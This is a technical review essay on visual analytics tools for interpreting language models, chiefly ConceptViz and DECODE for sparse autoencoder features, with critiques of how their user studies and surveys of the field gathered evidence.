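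Kahng and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour such as mode collapse on two-dimensional data would be easy to reproduce with more dimensions. One way to investigate is to train a generator on higher-dimensional data whose clusters are known. *VEEGAN* includes such a test, with ten clusters in a space of 1,200 dimensions. Software can count how many the generator covers, even though the clusters can't be plotted. This shows whether a failure persists in higher dimensions, though the modes of real photographs aren't known in advance.

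In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues, including Martin Wattenberg from the GAN Lab team, used very small networks for a similar reason, but for research rather than teaching. They knew the true features because they had created them. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that the geometric arrangements they had found would.

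## ConceptViz: searching for concepts among sparse autoencoder features

Elhage and colleagues had a list of the true features in their toy models, but nobody has one for a language model. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply candidates. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, has one for each layer of Gemma-2-2b, with about 426,000 features in total. Li and colleagues presented ConceptViz, a tool for searching these features, at IEEE VIS in November 2025. It has coordinated views like earlier visual analytics systems, but it displays SAE features, which come from mechanistic interpretability, and lets users intervene on them.

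Li and colleagues used feature explanations from Neuronpedia that GPT-4o-mini had written. The user types in a concept, ConceptViz finds features whose explanations resemble it, and the user checks whether those features behave as described. In the paper's main example, an expert searches for "plant".

### From a word to a layer

The software first uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn the query into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers. The model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software has already embedded every feature's explanation in the same way, so it can score each feature by the cosine of the angle between its explanation's vector and the query's. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way. A chart shows the scores of the 2,000 best matches.

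GPT-4o also suggests ways to improve the query. The expert accepted "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture" because the chart showed more high scores for it. Higher scores mean that the wording is closer to the explanations, but not necessarily to what the user wants to know. This rewording also steered the search towards vegetation before the expert had looked at any features.

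Next, the expert has to choose a layer, since each has its own SAE. The software takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches across all layers, ranks the SAEs by how many features each contributes to each list, and averages the three ranks:

AvgRank = (rank in top 10 + rank in top 100 + rank in top 1,000) / 3

Here are invented counts for a model with only three layers:

| Layer | Features in top 10 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 | Ranks | Average rank |
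|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 35 | 400 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 2 | 45 | 350 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 20 | 250 | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

Layer 4 comes first because it ranks high on all three lists. Li and colleagues average the ranks so that neither a few excellent matches nor a large number of loose ones can determine the result alone.

In the real search, the best matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4. But the ranking counts explanations that mention something like plants and doesn't measure how well a layer represents the concept. An SAE that divides plants into 30 narrow features will usually rank above one with a single feature that responds to plants reliably.

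### The map and the factory

The expert then sees a UMAP plot of the layer's 16,384 features, with the matches highlighted and a red pin marking the query. The software groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user has zoomed in. It labels each cluster with the five words that score highest on this measure:

score = (word's share of the cluster's explanations) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters that use the word)

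Words that occur in every cluster are removed because the logarithm of 1 is zero, which makes their score zero. The expert zoomed in from a scientific region to clusters about food and then the environment, and found feature 983, whose explanation is "references to plants and plant-related topics".

Clicking on the feature shows which words its direction promotes. The software multiplies the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each possible next token. The ten most promoted tokens that Neuronpedia lists for this feature are all forms of "plant" or "plants" with different capitalization and spacing, with no related words like "leaf" or "garden". The list fits a feature for vegetation, but it fits a feature for the word "plant" at least as well.

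The most original display in ConceptViz is a matrix that compares each feature's activations with its explanation. The software takes a sample of passages, ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature, and ranks them again by how similar their embeddings are to the explanation's. If the explanation is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. Here is an invented example for feature 983:

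| Passage | Rank by activation | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Water the plants every morning" | 1 | 1 |
| "The car plant cut 200 jobs" | 2 | 4 |
| "They planted a flag on the summit" | 3 | 3 |
| "Moss grows on damp stone" | 4 | 2 |

The second passage activates the feature strongly but doesn't match the explanation, so the explanation leaves something out. The explanation is also too broad, because the fourth passage matches it but hardly activates the feature. Together, the two passages suggest that the feature responds to a word rather than a topic.

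In the real matrix, the expert noticed a passage of the first kind, which used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert then entered other text containing the word, and the activations supported the same reading. Li and colleagues conclude that the feature mainly recognizes the word "plant", while associating it with the botanical meaning.

This corrects GPT-4o-mini's explanation, and the matrix made the error easy to find. But a mismatch in the matrix can also occur when the explanation is right. The passages are 128 tokens long, so one about a divorce might mention a house plant once. That mention could strongly activate a feature that does represent vegetation, even though the passage as a whole has little in common with the explanation.

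The scenario also does not show how often the feature responds to factories. According to Neuronpedia, it is active on 0.064 per cent of tokens, or about 3,000 of the 4.7 million in the data. A language model could sort all 3,000 by meaning, which would be much more informative than one passage.

### Steering a story about a garden

To steer the output, ConceptViz adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations of its layer while the model is writing:

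new activations = old activations + strength × W_dec[feature]

Here W_dec[feature] is the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. If a layer had two neurons with activations (1, 0.5) and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), a strength of 5 would change the activations to (4, 4.5). A negative strength pushes them the opposite way. The software displays the continuations for several strengths side by side.

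The expert asked the model to continue "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". With a positive steering strength, the text focused on plants. Without steering, it still described the garden but named fewer plants, and with a negative strength it shifted to the surroundings and the narrator's feelings. Li and colleagues regard this as causal evidence for what the feature means.

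The steering result is causal evidence that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature means, because a story about a garden is likely to mention plants anyway. The expert didn't steer a story about a car maker, where a feature for the word "plant" might have produced factories. The paper also doesn't compare the result with steering an unrelated feature or a random direction of the same length.

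The choice of layer 4 makes these checks more important. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of the same model, using Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. They strengthened each feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured whether its associated tokens became more likely. The effect was typically close to zero in the first half of the layers, where features mostly detect what is in the input. For example, strong steering with a layer 8 feature for the word "primary" made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary".

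Feature 983 may be an exception, or the garden in the prompt may explain much of the result. Repeating the test with a neutral prompt would help to show which. Arad and colleagues also found that discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful. Their score for this effect needs only one run of the model per feature, so a tool like ConceptViz could display it beside each search result.

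Negative steering has the further problem that a feature responding to the word "plant" was probably inactive at first, because the prompt doesn't contain that word. With nothing to remove, subtracting the feature's direction pushes the activations to values that ordinary text may never produce, and the change of subject could be a side effect.

### What twelve students were asked

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science. All had taken part in research on language models, and three had experience in explainability. After a 20-minute introduction, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had another 20 minutes to choose their own concept, such as food or history, and to find and check at least one feature for it.

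The students rated ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 4.33, for whether the system was easy to learn, to 4.67, for whether the workflow supported the whole analysis and whether they would use the system again. The steering view averaged 4.58. In interviews, one student complained that matching and non-matching features weren't clearly separated on the map, and said that users sometimes needed several attempts at steering before they learned anything.

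The paper doesn't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", whether they chose the same ones, or how long they took. There may be no single correct answer, but the researchers could have tested each student's choice on sentences labelled by emotion. The study therefore shows that students with suitable backgrounds liked the system, but not that they understood the model better after using it. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *From Attribution to Action*, saying that the study examined the interface and its usability but not how steering affected users' trust or mental models.

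Neuronpedia was also an obvious tool to compare ConceptViz with. It lets users search for features by the meaning of their explanations, run their own text through a model, and steer the output. *Announcing Neuronpedia Platform for Accelerating Research* had already described browsing explained features on a UMAP plot. ConceptViz adds the layer ranking, the suggested queries, the matrix and the links between views. Giving half the students Neuronpedia and the same task would have shown whether the students worked faster or more accurately with these additions.

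The online demonstration of ConceptViz uses stored results for the concept "superhero", and other queries require installing the system locally.

### A map of descriptions

The most serious weakness is that the map's points are embeddings of GPT-4o-mini's explanations rather than the features' own directions in the model. Two features with almost the same direction will be far apart if GPT-4o-mini described them differently, and unrelated features with similar descriptions will be neighbours. UMAP distorts the distances further. The search, the layer ranking and the cluster labels depend on the same explanations, so one wrong description affects all of them.

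Suppose a feature responds equally to seedlings and factories, but the examples given to GPT-4o-mini were mostly about factories, so it labeled the feature "industrial facilities". A search for vegetation will rank the feature low, and the map will place it among features about manufacturing. The user would see the mistake in the matrix as soon as she clicked on the feature, but nothing in the search gives her a reason to click. ConceptViz is therefore much better for correcting the explanations of features that a search turns up than for discovering mislabeled features.

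One function partly avoids this problem. It lets users select tokens in their own text and see which other features those tokens strongly activate, whatever the features' explanations. In the paper's second scenario, an expert who had found feature 6610 in layer 11, described as referring to superhero characters, used this function on names such as Superman and Batman. The names also activated three other features, in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific. The labels made the expert doubt that these features had much to do with superheroes, and the texts that most strongly activated one of them, feature 12945, were indeed a jumble.

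The expert was more interested in feature 9638 because it was close to 6610 on the map. It responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that 6610 represents heroes in general and 9638 characters from entertainment franchises. Even here, the explanations influenced which features received attention, but tests with chosen names produced a distinction that was missing from the explanations.

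Li and colleagues accept that ConceptViz is only as reliable as the SAEs and explanations it uses. They reply that it encourages users to verify explanations, and that better SAEs and explanations can replace the current ones as they appear. Verification helps with any feature the user opens, as the factory example shows, but not with features that never appear in the search results. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise consider ConceptViz effective for targeted searches but unsuited to discovering unknown failures.

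Other researchers have made similar maps. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive UMAP plot of 16,384 Gemma Scope features, labeled by a language model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) also arranges features by the embeddings of their explanations, using 36,864 features from another model, and adds a hierarchy of increasingly detailed maps. The paper includes a use case but no user study.

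### Mapping directions, or starting from a mistake

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) maps the directions themselves, using larger Gemma-2-2b SAEs with about 65,000 features per layer. It starts from prepared lists of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and displays only features whose explanations are similar enough to a listed concept.

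Beside a UMAP plot, their tool draws a graph based on the feature directions in their original space, without reducing them to two dimensions. It treats each direction as a point and covers the points with overlapping balls. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a point. If one ball contains features for sugar and honey and another contains honey and bee, the shared honey feature links their nodes. In one case, the graph kept together two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space, although UMAP had distorted their proximity.

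Searches for "fox" repeatedly returned features about Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbour. A map of explanations would probably have placed the news channel far from the wolf and hidden this connection. Yan and colleagues still use explanations to decide which features to display, which they call a key limitation. They report examples of the tool's findings, but no user study.

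Labarta and colleagues start from a mistake instead of a concept. Their tool, SemanticLens, works with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It ranks SAE features by their estimated contribution to one prediction, calculated as the feature's activation times the rate at which the score changes with that activation. Users then move a slider *m* between −1 and 1:

new activation = old activation × (1 + m)

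At −1 the feature is off, and at 1 it is twice as strong. Unlike the steering in ConceptViz, this scaling has no effect on a feature that was already inactive, so it is a cleaner test of whether the prediction depended on the feature.

Eight machine learning researchers and engineers used SemanticLens on two known faults. In one, text written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status ones. All eight corrected the predictions for both faults, after an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. One person fixed the first fault in four attempts without recognizing what was wrong.

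After steering, six of the eight participants based their trust on how the model had responded. Labarta and colleagues caution that steering always came second, so practice may explain some of the change, and that the perfect success rate reflects faults that were easy to see. Correcting one prediction also doesn't show that the same change would improve the model on other images. Seven participants valued the example images for each feature, while four found the written descriptions confusing. Poor descriptions do less harm in this tool because the ranking doesn't use them.

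*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies the same idea to text. Its tool can rank features by how often a classifier is wrong on the texts that activate them. Five doctoral students tried it, and one called it a nice tool but said "it will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

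## DECODE: checking automated explanations of features by human judgment

ConceptViz searches explanations written by a language model, and a wrong explanation can keep a feature from appearing in any search. DECODE, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a visual analytics system for finding features whose explanations can't be trusted. It is meant for interpretability researchers who want to check an SAE before relying on it, for example in a safety audit. Kim and colleagues tried it on 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b, a larger model from the same family as the one used in ConceptViz.

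### Models that grade their own explanations

The method that DECODE checks was first applied to neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 had written and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used only its wording to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

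Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, because a language model both writes the explanation and judges it. The real activations provide a partial outside check, since they come from the network under study and an explanation that predicts them badly should get a low score. But researchers have no independent record of the right explanation. A low score is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have missed the pattern or the feature may have no pattern to explain, and these problems need different remedies.

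### Three explainers and three scores

DECODE uses three explanations of each feature, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It gives each explanation three scores, using methods from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). For the *fuzzing* score, Llama reads the explanation and texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. For the *detection* score, it reads the explanation and unmarked texts, and judges which texts activate the feature.

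The *embedding* score does not need such a judge. The software measures how similar each text is to the explanation, and the score is the fraction of pairs in which the activating text is more similar than the non-activating one. For example, if two activating texts have similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and two non-activating texts have 0.4 and 0.1, the activating text is more similar in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5 on all three measures.

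Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and only 0.32 for embedding. Later work suggests that even fuzzing and detection scores are unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When they reworded the explanations, detection reached 0.82 and 0.93 in the two models they tested, but fuzzing only 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a new random sample of activating texts, detection fell to 0.18 and 0.07. A feature's score may therefore depend mostly on which texts were sampled.

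The position of the marked token can even reveal the answer to a fuzzing test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. In 91 per cent of the activating texts, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on Chen's reconstruction of the marks, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanation. Those models don't seem to have used the token's position, and Chen didn't test the scores that Kim and colleagues computed themselves. But a high fuzzing score is hard to interpret without knowing how such a rule would score on the same texts.

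An accurate explanation may also reveal little about what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B, which is also DECODE's scorer, often gave these SAEs' features fuzzing scores similar to those for trained models. Many features of the random models responded to just one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe.

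### Agreement between explainers

Because no single score is dependable, DECODE also measures whether the explainers agree. This follows a practice in qualitative research, where several people label the same interview and compare their labels. The software splits each explanation into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote *p* phrases, each one has a weight of 1/*p*, so that a wordy explainer counts no more than a terse one. For a group *k* with phrases from Eₖ different explainers, out of N in total:

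Sₖ = (Eₖ − 1) / (N − 1) × (sum of the weights in the group)

consensus = (S₁ + S₂ + … ) / N

Suppose each of the three explainers writes one phrase. If two write "legal terms" and the third writes "formal language", the "legal terms" group scores (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 2 = 1. The "formal language" group scores zero because it contains only one explainer. The consensus is 1/3. If all three write "legal terms", the single group scores 1 × 3 = 3 and the consensus is 1. If one explainer then adds a second phrase that no other explainer uses, the "legal terms" group's weights add up to 2.5 and the consensus drops to 0.83.

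Agreement between explainers is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found.

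A free-text explanation can be wrong in far more than three ways, so two explainers are less likely to agree by chance. But they can still choose the same obvious topic and miss the same spelling detail, or agree on something true but useless, such as "technical terms". Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores varied widely, so agreement doesn't show that the scores are reliable either.

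### Three stages and five categories

DECODE asks the user one question at a time. The first stage looks for faults in the SAE that only a comparison of features can reveal. The second asks whether a feature's explanations are adequate, and the third asks what went wrong if they aren't. Every feature ends up in one of five categories:

| Category | What the user finds | Source of the fault | Possible remedy |
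|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE | Retrain the SAE |
| Well explained | The explanations match the activating texts | None | Keep the feature |
| Missed syntax | The explanations omit a pattern of form, such as a shared word ending | Explainers | Write new explanations |
| Missed context | The explanations omit a shared topic or tone | Explainers | Write new explanations |
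| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | SAE | Retrain the SAE or discard the feature |

Comparing all 16,384 features would mean inspecting about 134 million pairs. The first stage is therefore limited to pairs of features whose directions have a cosine similarity above an adjustable threshold (0.40 by default). For each pair, it shows the texts that activate each feature, one set above the other.

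One of the study's three experts found the best example, a pair of related features. Feature 13256 activated only on "state", and its explanation, "references to 'state'", was accurate. Feature 13143 activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and also looked sound on its own. Reading the two together, the expert noticed that 13143 seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", and labelled the pair as incoherent splitting. The "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on "short" has the same kind of fault. Anyone who used 13143 to find words beginning with "sta" would miss one of the most common. Scoring the features separately would seldom expose this, since few randomly chosen texts contain "state".

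In the second stage, the user reads 20 texts that activate the feature at various strengths, looks for a pattern, and compares it with the phrases the explainers agreed on. The scores appear below. A low fuzzing score with a high detection score, for example, suggests that an explanation has the right topic but the wrong tokens. The third stage shows the texts twice, with repeated word forms marked in one copy and similar meanings in the other. The user can then decide that the explanation was right after all.

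### Spreading a few labels to 16,384 features

Nobody can inspect every feature this way, so DECODE trains a support vector machine on the user's labels to classify the rest. This type of classifier finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of labelled examples. DECODE represents each feature with 11 numbers that summarize its scores, consensus and activations, and each pair in the first stage with eight numbers.

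For example, if the classifier used only the average score and the consensus, it might put the boundary where they add up to 1. A feature with an average score of 0.8 and a consensus of 0.6 would then fall far on the "well explained" side. One with 0.5 and 0.4 would fall just on the "needs revision" side, so the classifier would be much less certain about it.

DECODE changes how it selects features for the user to label as the work proceeds. It first divides the candidates into 20 clusters, or 30 in the last stage, and presents the most typical member of each. It then presents the candidates closest to the classifier's decision boundary, and finally those where the classifier is confident but two classifiers of other kinds disagree with it. A chart shows how many predictions changed after each new label. When few are still changing, the user sets a confidence threshold and the classifier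 labels everything beyond it. The user can then have the remaining cases labeled by which side of the boundary they fall on or, in the first two stages, assign them a default category.

The main weakness is that the classifier's input doesn't include the texts. A person can recognize a missed word ending by reading them, but two features with quite different faults can have nearly the same 11 numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails in such cases.

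### What three experts did with it

Kim and colleagues recruited three researchers with between one and three years' experience in interpretability. After a 30-minute tutorial, each worked through all three stages in about two hours (112 to 132 minutes). This table shows how many features each expert put in a final category by hand, followed by the total after the labels had spread:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
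|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |

The experts' totals for the "well explained" category ranged from 45 to 51 per cent of the features, although the experts had labelled fewer than 1 per cent of the features by hand. The similarity is less surprising because they shared a default threshold, and the second stage automatically rejects features whose average score falls below it. Kim and colleagues chose this default partly because it divides the features into roughly equal groups. The totals for rare categories are much less stable. Three labels for missed syntax became 70 in one session, and six became 1,187 in another.

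The experts made little use of the scores. One disregarded them, another said they had hardly influenced any decision, and the third consulted them but never changed the initial judgment. This may have been sensible, given how unstable such scores are. But according to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), comparing a description with activating examples measures only recall, or how much of the feature's activity the description covers. The description "English words" would pass that test for almost any feature. In DECODE, only the scores test whether an explanation also fits texts that don't activate the feature, so experts who ignore them may accept explanations that are too broad.

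### Testing the labels against a reference set

To measure label quality, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had given a final category by hand. One author and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 labelled these features independently. The author then read Claude's reasons and chose the final labels without seeing the experts' labels. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, roughly twice the experts' slowest average for any stage.

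The measure is macro-F1. A category's F1 combines precision (the share of features given that label that belong in the category) with recall (the share of features in the category that were given the label). Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five categories, so rare categories have a large effect for their size. Only 11 reference features belong to missed context. If someone finds three of them and wrongly gives the label to five others, the F1 is 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 5 + 8) = 0.32. Finding two more raises it to 0.48, which adds about 0.03 to the macro-F1.

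| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Scores alone, with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and spread labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, spread labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

A single expert's session was therefore barely better overall than the scores alone, because of the spread labels. The three experts' combined result of 0.62 involves no spread labels, because the reference set contains only features that one of them had labelled by hand, and the combined result used a manual label whenever one existed. It should be compared with the 0.60 to 0.65 that single experts achieved on their manual labels, and by that standard combining the experts improved little. Replacing spread labels with manual ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, compared with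 nine from majority voting. The 0.62 also doesn't cover the other 16,151 features, nearly all of which still depend on the classifier.

The figures of 0.23 to 0.29 may understate how good the spread labels are, because the reference set includes many features that DECODE selected for being hard to classify. One expert suggested checking a random sample of the confidently classified features, which would give a much fairer estimate.

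The experts did better on noisy features. The scores alone identified only 10 per cent of them and labelled 58 per cent as well explained. Across their sessions, the experts identified 67 to 87 per cent, including the spread labels. Part of this difference comes from the experts being stricter, since labelling every feature as noisy would find all the noisy ones. The experts recognized 55 to 75 per cent of the well-explained features, compared with 84 per cent for the scores, and 23 to 44 per cent of the incoherent splits, compared with 77 per cent. A researcher who wants to keep unreliable features out of later work may accept losing some good ones.

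The automated baseline was also weak. It accepted explanations with an average score as low as 0.35, although random guessing would give 0.5. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) might have been a better baseline, because it uses four separate scores to distinguish bad descriptions from bad features. In one of its examples, a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" had the description "belt". New sentences about belts did not activate the feature, but the real texts that activated it did mention belts, so the scores indicated an imprecise description rather than a noisy feature. FADE also measures whether steering with a feature produces the described concept, while DECODE includes no such intervention. Because FADE uses a language model as the judge, comparing it with DECODE would have shown more clearly what human judgment adds.

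All these figures measure agreement with one author, who could consult Claude's reasons. Kim and colleagues say that the reference set reflects this author's reading of the categories and isn't independent ground truth. Giving the author Claude's reasons also makes a language model part of the procedure that was supposed to check language models.

### Seeing the model's answer first

An experiment outside interpretability shows more clearly how much such exposure matters. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community conversations by theme, some with suggestions from GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the labels of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more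 confident.

This is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. The effect on DECODE's reference set was probably smaller, because the author labelled each feature before reading Claude's reasons and knew the subject far better than a crowdworker. There is no way to tell which of the compared methods benefited from it.

Kim and colleagues also report anchoring among their experts. Expert 2 usually read the explainers' shared phrases before the activating texts. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the explanation, but accepted it in the third stage after noticing wordings such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other rejections in this way. The other two experts, who looked for a pattern in the texts first, did not show this tendency.

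Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and they may not have been mistakes. "Citation omitted" does describe something missing, and the third stage allows reversals so that users can correct an earlier oversight. Expert 1 also once took a candidate, "careful examination of records", from the shared phrases but rejected it after rereading the texts. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment gives more reason for caution.

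Kim and colleagues recommend that such systems make users examine the evidence before they see the explainers' consensus. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, already does this by revealing the model's answer only after annotators have recorded their own. DECODE doesn't enforce this order. Its first stage deliberately displays the highest-scoring explanation above the texts as a starting point for interpretation.

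### Whether noisy features are really noise

All three experts found that most faults came from the SAE. This finding doesn't depend on the classifier, because it holds among the features they labelled by hand, where noisy features outnumbered those with a missed pattern by 16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6. The features weren't a random sample, so these ratios can't be generalized to the whole SAE, but they support Kim and colleagues' view that better explainer prompts would leave most of the problem unsolved. Kim and colleagues don't consider the labels good enough to determine what is wrong with any one feature, especially when the choice is between missed syntax and missed context.

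"Noisy" also means only that an expert saw no pattern in 20 texts. Some features are easier to understand from what they make the model write than from the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma-2-9b, one layer after the layer Kim and colleagues used. It causes words about reputation to appear in the output, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. DECODE shows the texts that activate a feature but not the tokens it promotes, so an expert could easily mistake such a feature for noise and conclude that the SAE needs retraining. Kim and colleagues accept that these features may need their own category. Displaying the promoted tokens and letting users steer with the feature, as ConceptViz does, would help identify them. Expert 3 also asked to be able to type in a new text and see whether the feature activates, which ConceptViz allows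 too.

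## What surveys of the literature found about its evidence

Kim and colleagues scored DECODE's users against a reference set, but the evidence for most of the earlier systems consists of case studies and users' opinions. Several surveys have examined how common each kind of evidence is in the wider literature. One team of reviewers called the advantages of these systems "undeniable", another claimed "unequivocal evidence" of their merits, and a third found that most papers gave no evidence of any effect on the model. The surveys cover many of the same papers, so the reviewers disagree mostly about what counts as evidence.

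### Six questions for sorting the field

*Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (2023) gives an idea of the field's size. It covers 143 papers published between 2016 and 2022, of which 81 concern deep learning and 62 older kinds of machine learning. In 2018, when there was less to read, Hohman and colleagues had organized the work on deep learning by six questions:

| Question | Categories |
|---|---|
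| Why visualize a network? | To interpret or explain it; to debug and improve it; to compare and select models; to teach |
| Who uses the display? | Model developers; model users; non-experts |
| What does it show? | The architecture; learned weights; individual units; activations as points in high-dimensional space; aggregated information |
| How does it show this? | Diagrams of the architecture; dimensionality reduction and scatter plots; line charts of changing measurements; exploration of single inputs; interactive experiments; attribution and feature visualization |
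| When do people use it? | During training; after training |
| Where do people use it? | Area of application; place of publication |

Together, the answers describe a piece of work. In a hypothetical example from Hohman and colleagues, model developers (who) want to interpret what a convolutional network has learned (why). After training (when), they display the network's activations (what) in a t-SNE plot (how) for an urban planning problem (where).

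The survey summarized 38 representative works this way, drawn from machine learning conferences, *Distill* and research blogs as well as visualization venues. Its table therefore includes two articles by Chris Olah, who later co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, alongside ActiVis.

Hohman and colleagues place ActiVis under "who" with tools for model users, meaning people with some technical background who are new to neural networks. This fits most users of Facebook's platform. They cite it under "why" among tools for debugging and improving models, because its users can find misclassified inputs and try out familiar test cases. Two of the survey's four authors, Kahng and Chau, had built ActiVis and so knew its purpose well.

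The six questions in Hohman and colleagues' survey cover a system's purpose but not whether its display helped anyone. They noted whether each work included an evaluation and called for better studies of usability and usefulness, but they did not include the results in their scheme. They also pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of interpretability, which makes it hard to say when a display has achieved it. They wrote that few of the tools for model developers had been widely adopted.

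### Sixty-seven systems for explaining networks

*State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) classifies systems by how researchers tested them. The team collected 196 papers and kept 67 that describe an interactive system for explaining a deep network. At least two members read each paper, and they recorded 38 characteristics, including the intended users, the type of evaluation and whether the code was available.

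La Rosa and colleagues sorted the systems by the kind of explanation each gives, and a system can belong to several categories. The largest category, with 40 systems, is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the prediction. Another 22 systems, including Summit, show what neurons or layers have learned to recognize. Fewer systems retrieve similar training examples, as Seq2Seq-Vis does, or look for the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. The last category, under which they discuss ActiVis, covers patterns in a model's behaviour across many inputs.

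In 37 of the 67 systems, users can select, filter and zoom but can't change anything in the model or its input. Another 20 let users change the input. Only ten let them change the model's internals, such as its activations or attention weights, which is necessary for testing by intervention. La Rosa and colleagues found that just six systems, including Seq2Seq-Vis, support checking a hypothesis as well as exploring.

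The 22 systems that show learned features are the closest in aim to mechanistic interpretability. According to the survey, none of them supports "what if" analysis, though NeuroCartography is arguably an exception because of its concept cascade. Researchers who wanted to know what a neuron represents usually couldn't test their answer in the same tool.

The evaluations were mostly informal. For 24 of the 67 systems, the only evaluation was a usage scenario, in which the researchers demonstrate their own system without other participants. Only five papers, including the one on NeuroCartography, had a user study with quantitative results. That category includes questionnaire studies, so a study can qualify without measuring how accurate users' conclusions were.

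The main obstacle to independent checks was missing code, since 42 of the papers came with neither code nor an online demonstration. Three members of the team tried to use the 23 systems whose code was public. They judged four difficult to use because of poor documentation, but the other 19 were easy to use and their results were easy to reproduce.

La Rosa and colleagues also reported gaps in whom and what the systems served:

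- Ten systems were meant for people with little or no knowledge of deep learning, compared with 30 for people who apply existing architectures and 27 for people who design new ones.
- The median delay between the first publication of a type of model and a visual analytics system for it was four years, although it was only two for transformers.
- Few systems used explanation methods that were then current. Only five included any of three popular ones (SHAP, Grad-CAM and LIME).
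- Of the 234 authors, 170 came from visual analytics, and only 23 had published at least two papers on explainable AI.

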